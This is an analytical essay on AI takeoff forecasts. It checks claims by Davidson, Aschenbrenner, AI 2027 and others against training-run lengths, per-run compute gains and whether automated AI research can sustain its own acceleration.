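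Surveys have a different weakness, which is that staff can describe which tasks AI makes easier but can't observe how long the same project would have taken without it. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also point to a 2025 study by Joel Becker and co-authors, which found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. The upward trend across surveys is more credible than any one survey's estimate. Counts of lines of code don't rely on staff's memory, but eight times as many lines needn't mean eight times as much progress.

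Forethought suggests a more useful milestone, the point at which a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It guesses that the two together might then progress ten times as fast as the humans alone. A company could not easily test whether it had reached this milestone, but the milestone has the advantage of being defined by research output instead of the share of tasks or the volume of code.

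### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which one more point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so r is 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

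Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff now work four times as fast, each point has added about 9% to their speed (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the 15% threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. A fourfold gain in engineering speed would raise research output by less than fourfold, since research needs chips as well as labour.

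The conclusion is fragile, however. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of each point to be rising. If the last nine points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have added about 17%, enough to reach the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. In one of the estimates they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so even the average gain would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference suggests that research effort is now growing faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

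Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, for example in making models faster to run, and less in designing new architectures. If two parts of a training method each account for half of its compute, and AI makes one part 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, the whole method becomes only about twice as efficient.

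Better data could narrow the uncertainty considerably. No public figures show how much AI companies spend on running models for research, or how that spending affects the rate of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but those about doubling the researchers would help estimate how far a sudden supply of AI labour could shorten the time between runs.

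## Takeoff forecasts checked against the number of runs they allow

Anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff is making an implicit claim about training runs. If runs last three months and each starts when the previous one ends, four fit in a year. All of that year's progress must then come from those four runs or from improvements that don't require a new one.

By Davidson and Houlden's measure, three years of recent progress is a thousandfold rise in effective compute, and ten years is a rise of 10^10. If the stock of chips and the length of runs stay fixed, better algorithms must supply all of it. With n equal steps, each run has to multiply effective compute by the nth root of the total:

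| Length of run | Runs in a year | Gain per run for 3 years' progress in a year | Gain per run for 10 years' progress in a year | Runs in four months | Gain per run for 3 years' progress in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 5.6 times | 316 times | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.8 times | 6.8 times | 4 | 5.6 times |
| 10 days | 36 | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 12 | 1.8 times |

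If each training run takes three months, fitting three years' progress into one year requires each run to achieve what recently took nine months, which is demanding but perhaps possible. Fitting in ten years' progress requires each run to be a 316-fold step up from the last. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) puts GPT-3's training run at about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. A developer would have to repeat that jump every three months without any new chips.

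These figures probably understate the gain each run must bring. The first of the four runs starts on the first day, so it can't use anything the new AI researchers discover. If it brings no improvement, the other three must each bring a tenfold gain to achieve three years' progress, or a gain of about 2,150-fold to achieve ten. If design and training overlap as in the earlier example, a year of three-month runs also contains only two full generations in each chain, rather than four.

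### Start and end points

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) has the widest range of any well-known forecast. Davidson and Houlden quote it as arguing for an intelligence explosion that lasts "months or years, or days or seconds". Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth but, according to Davidson, didn't try to make quantitative predictions, so the range comes without probabilities. Davidson and Houlden add that in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

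The short end of that range leaves no time for a training run. At the latency limit of 3.6 milliseconds per step, fewer than 300 steps fit in a second, and the example run in the section on engineering limits needs 600,000. A takeoff lasting several days might be barely long enough for one very short frontier run. Almost all the improvement would have to come from changing finished models, and the coding agent that rewrote its own scaffold took about eight hours per round. A takeoff in days is possible only if such short rounds can produce far larger gains than anyone has yet shown.

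Later forecasts are more definite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his in part II of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence". *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, includes a "superhuman coder". Lifland described this on the Lawfare podcast as an AI that matches the best human coder but is much faster and cheaper. In the table, AGI means AI that can do practically any cognitive task as well as a human professional.

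| Forecast | Start | End | Time between | Three-month runs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, before AGI | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate all of them | median 3 years, 80% range 0.3 to 20 | 12 at the median |
| Davidson, after AGI | AGI | AI far better than people at practically all cognitive tasks | probably under a year | fewer than 4 |
| Situational Awareness | AI fully automates AI research | vastly superhuman AI | about a year, possibly months or a few years | about 4 |
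| *AI 2027* | superhuman coder | superintelligence | months, within 2027 | fewer than 4 |

### Fast progress with only a few runs

Davidson's forecast for the period before AGI allows quite long training runs. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. If developers covered that gap by training one new model a year for three years, each would need about 22 times the effective compute of the last, and part of that increase would come from more and better chips.

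Davidson first calculated that people would take about eight years to cross this gap without help from AI. In a fuller simulation, where AI also speeds up research and economic growth, the crossing takes five years with his best-guess inputs. The median across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is 2.9 years. The model leaves out delays from training and deploying AI, so Davidson used his judgement to lengthen takeoff by about 30% in general, but he also gave more weight to a sudden jump in capability.

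Training time matters more after AGI. Davidson expects the first doubling of software to take a month or less. Suppose software keeps doubling once a month, and each three-month training run starts as soon as the previous one ends. The fourth run starts after nine doublings, so the model that finishes after a year has 512 times the effective compute of the first. That is nearly three years of progress at the recent rate. With three-month runs, his forecast of one year from AGI to superintelligence is reasonable if the gap is about three years of such progress, but too short if it is ten.

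Aschenbrenner expects a decade of progress in a year or less. He counts only progress in algorithms, at half an order of magnitude a year, so his decade is a 10^5-fold gain, while Davidson and Houlden's is 10^10-fold. By their measure, his decade is five years of progress. To fit it into a year of four three-month runs, each run would have to bring an 18-fold gain.

The argument in Situational Awareness barely depends on successive training runs. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems doing the work of 100 million human researchers, but assumes they make progress only ten times as fast because they have to share limited compute for experiments. That would raise progress from half an order of magnitude a year to five orders of magnitude a year, even if no model ever helped build its successor. He thinks each advance would probably also speed up later ones, but he doesn't rely on that. Training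 time then matters mainly at the end, when the developer has to train a model using the year's discoveries.

He suggests that developers could do only a handful of large runs that year, or spend one of the five orders of magnitude on cutting a run from months to days. We can compare these options by assuming a steady tenfold pace and requiring the last run to finish within the year:

| Length of last run | Starts on day | Effective compute, relative to a 90-day run at the start |
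|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 275 | about 6,000 times |
| 32 days | 333 | about 13,000 times |
| 9 days | 356 | about 7,500 times |

The 90-day run cannot use the last quarter of the year's discoveries, while the nine-day run can use nearly all of them but does only a tenth as much arithmetic. A run of about a month is best, which agrees with the earlier calculation of optimal run length. Each option gives roughly a tenth of the full 100,000-fold gain, a fairly small correction to a forecast this rough.

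Run length matters even less if the explosion is much smaller, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect. According to Davidson and Houlden, the two doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. A single three-month run could deliver that tenfold gain, as could two runs of about 3.2-fold each. If Erdil and Barnett are right, shorter runs might end the explosion a few months sooner but wouldn't increase the total progress.

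### Speed-ups that shorten everything

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote a separate takeoff forecast to support *AI 2027*. According to Davidson and Houlden, it relies less on estimates of returns to research than on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. That time includes waiting for training runs, so dividing all of it by a speed-up factor assumes that runs get shorter too.

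Suppose the work would take people three years, with two years of research and four consecutive three-month training runs. If everything went 30 times as fast, it would take 37 days. If only the research sped up that much, it would still take nearly 13 months.

Davidson and Houlden report the speed-ups in *AI 2027* as fivefold from a superhuman coder and 417-fold from a superhuman AI researcher, after allowing for limited compute. A three-month run that went 417 times as fast would take about five hours, but the shortest useful frontier run probably takes at least three days. The late stages of such a forecast therefore require either very large gains from each run or a lot of progress without full runs.

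Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their model gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. They give about the same chance to ten years of progress in one year. If training runs took three months, each would have to be a 316-fold step up from the last to achieve that.

AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both the automation of coding and the takeoff that follows. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. Developers would then have more time to learn how to shorten their runs, but less reason to do so because of the smaller speed-up.

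METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that takeoff in the AI Futures Model comes from a second phase, in which AI has superhuman "research taste" (judgement about which research to pursue). Better taste could reduce the number of experiments and failed runs, but it wouldn't shorten any one run.

### Two estimates that seem to conflict

In a March 2025 note for Forethought on retraining, Davidson judged that a software intelligence explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs were still long. Five months later, he and Houlden gave a 40% chance of three years' progress in four months, which is enough time for only one three-month run.

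The two estimates have different endpoints. The first ends when capability goes to infinity, and the second after a thousandfold gain in effective compute. The headline model behind the second also has no separate step for retraining. We can see how much each difference matters by using the equations that reconstruct Forethought's spreadsheet, with N = 3:

| Length of first run | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
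|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 110 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 120 days | 160 days |
| 30 days | 200 days | 265 days |
| 100 days | 350 days | 450 days |

With a 100-day first run, stopping at a thousandfold gain saves 100 days, and leaving out retraining saves another 240. But with a ten-day first run, three years of progress takes about four months even with retraining. So the two estimates are compatible if developers have already cut their runs to about ten days by the time AI takes over the research.

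Davidson and Houlden's version with retraining still gives a 41% chance because it has no long first run. Some of their simulations also start much faster than the spreadsheet.

### Ways around long runs

Ten-day runs look technically plausible, but developers have little reason to adopt them until algorithms improve much faster than they do now. If AI suddenly automated research, a long run might already be under way. The developer could abandon that run and start a shorter one with better methods, but would lose the work already done.

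Gains that don't require a full training run could help a great deal. Aschenbrenner thinks it highly plausible that AI researchers would begin by finding a reinforcement learning method worth a couple of orders of magnitude. If that method gave a 100-fold gain, the one three-month run would need to add only a tenfold gain to fit three years' progress into four months. But the run would have to start within the first month, and a month of algorithmic progress brings only about a 2.6-fold gain, even at ten times the recent trend given in Situational Awareness.

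A developer can take larger steps without shortening its runs, but each run becomes riskier. If it combines several orders of magnitude of new improvements in one run, it must rely on small experiments to predict whether they will work together at full scale. A failed three-month run would take up a quarter of the year. Aschenbrenner himself finds the prospect of larger steps "kind of scary", because capability might jump from one model to the next instead of rising fairly steadily.

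According to a 2023 summary of Davidson's report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sceptics expect AI researchers to quickly do all the work they can without a new run or new chips, and then sit idle until they get one or the other. Davidson accepts that expensive experiments and repeated runs of several months could slow progress after AGI, but he still expects superintelligence within a year.

He also makes the best case he can for a slow takeoff before AGI. Good data may take a long time to collect, AI may need entirely new kinds of algorithm, and AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers. The evidence from these games is weaker than it looks, because the human range includes amateurs, and AI may cross the range of paid professionals much faster.

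Most of these forecasts, like Davidson and Houlden's, leave out delays that people might choose to impose. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no government or self-imposed slowdown before the superhuman coder arrives. Davidson allows for ordinary testing but not for an unusually large effort to slow down. If a four-month takeoff included a three-month training run and a delay as long as OpenAI's two 2026 pauses combined (25 days), less than a week would remain for everything else.

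### What the forecasts are worth as evidence

Nobody can yet test these forecasts directly, because no company has fully automated its AI research. Related forecasts have missed in both directions. Within nine months of publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for automated coding by years. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a miss in the opposite direction. The median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. For the best model measured when the forecast was made, the equivalent figure was about five hours. About a month later, a new model's figure was estimated at about 12 hours, so 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings expected by the end of the year had already happened, though the 12 hours should not be taken literally, according to the post.

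Aschenbrenner's timetable has held up reasonably well so far. He expected AI engineers to speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 and 2027, and technical workers have told METR of gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But those gains are self-reported, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace. Neither finding is much evidence about whether a tenfold speed-up will follow.

The results also depend heavily on inputs that no one knows well. METR found that changing one parameter could move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do comes more easily than the last. Davidson's median assumption is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations. His shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, reports that if the requirement is lowered to about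 10^31, the chance of AI going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year rises from roughly 25% to 40%. He also assumed that training algorithms take two and a half years to double in efficiency, while Epoch later estimated about eight months. A faster rate would shorten the takeoff he forecasts.

Agreement among the forecasters is weaker evidence than it appears, because they have influenced one another. Davidson's 2023 report thanks Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Aschenbrenner and Erdil for feedback. Aschenbrenner cites Davidson's modelling to support his own view, and Davidson and Houlden use interviews from *AI 2027* to estimate their initial speed-up. Astral Codex Ten suspected that people forecasting when AGI will arrive adjust their inputs until the answer matches prevailing opinion, but was less suspicious of Davidson's takeoff estimate because in 2023 there was no prevailing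 opinion on takeoff speed to match.

Forecasters could make their claims much easier to check by stating how long they expect training runs to last and how large a gain they expect from each. A forecast of monthly runs with twofold gains would start to look wrong within a few months if a company's runs still took a hundred days, but a forecast that gives only the date of superintelligence could go unchallenged for years.
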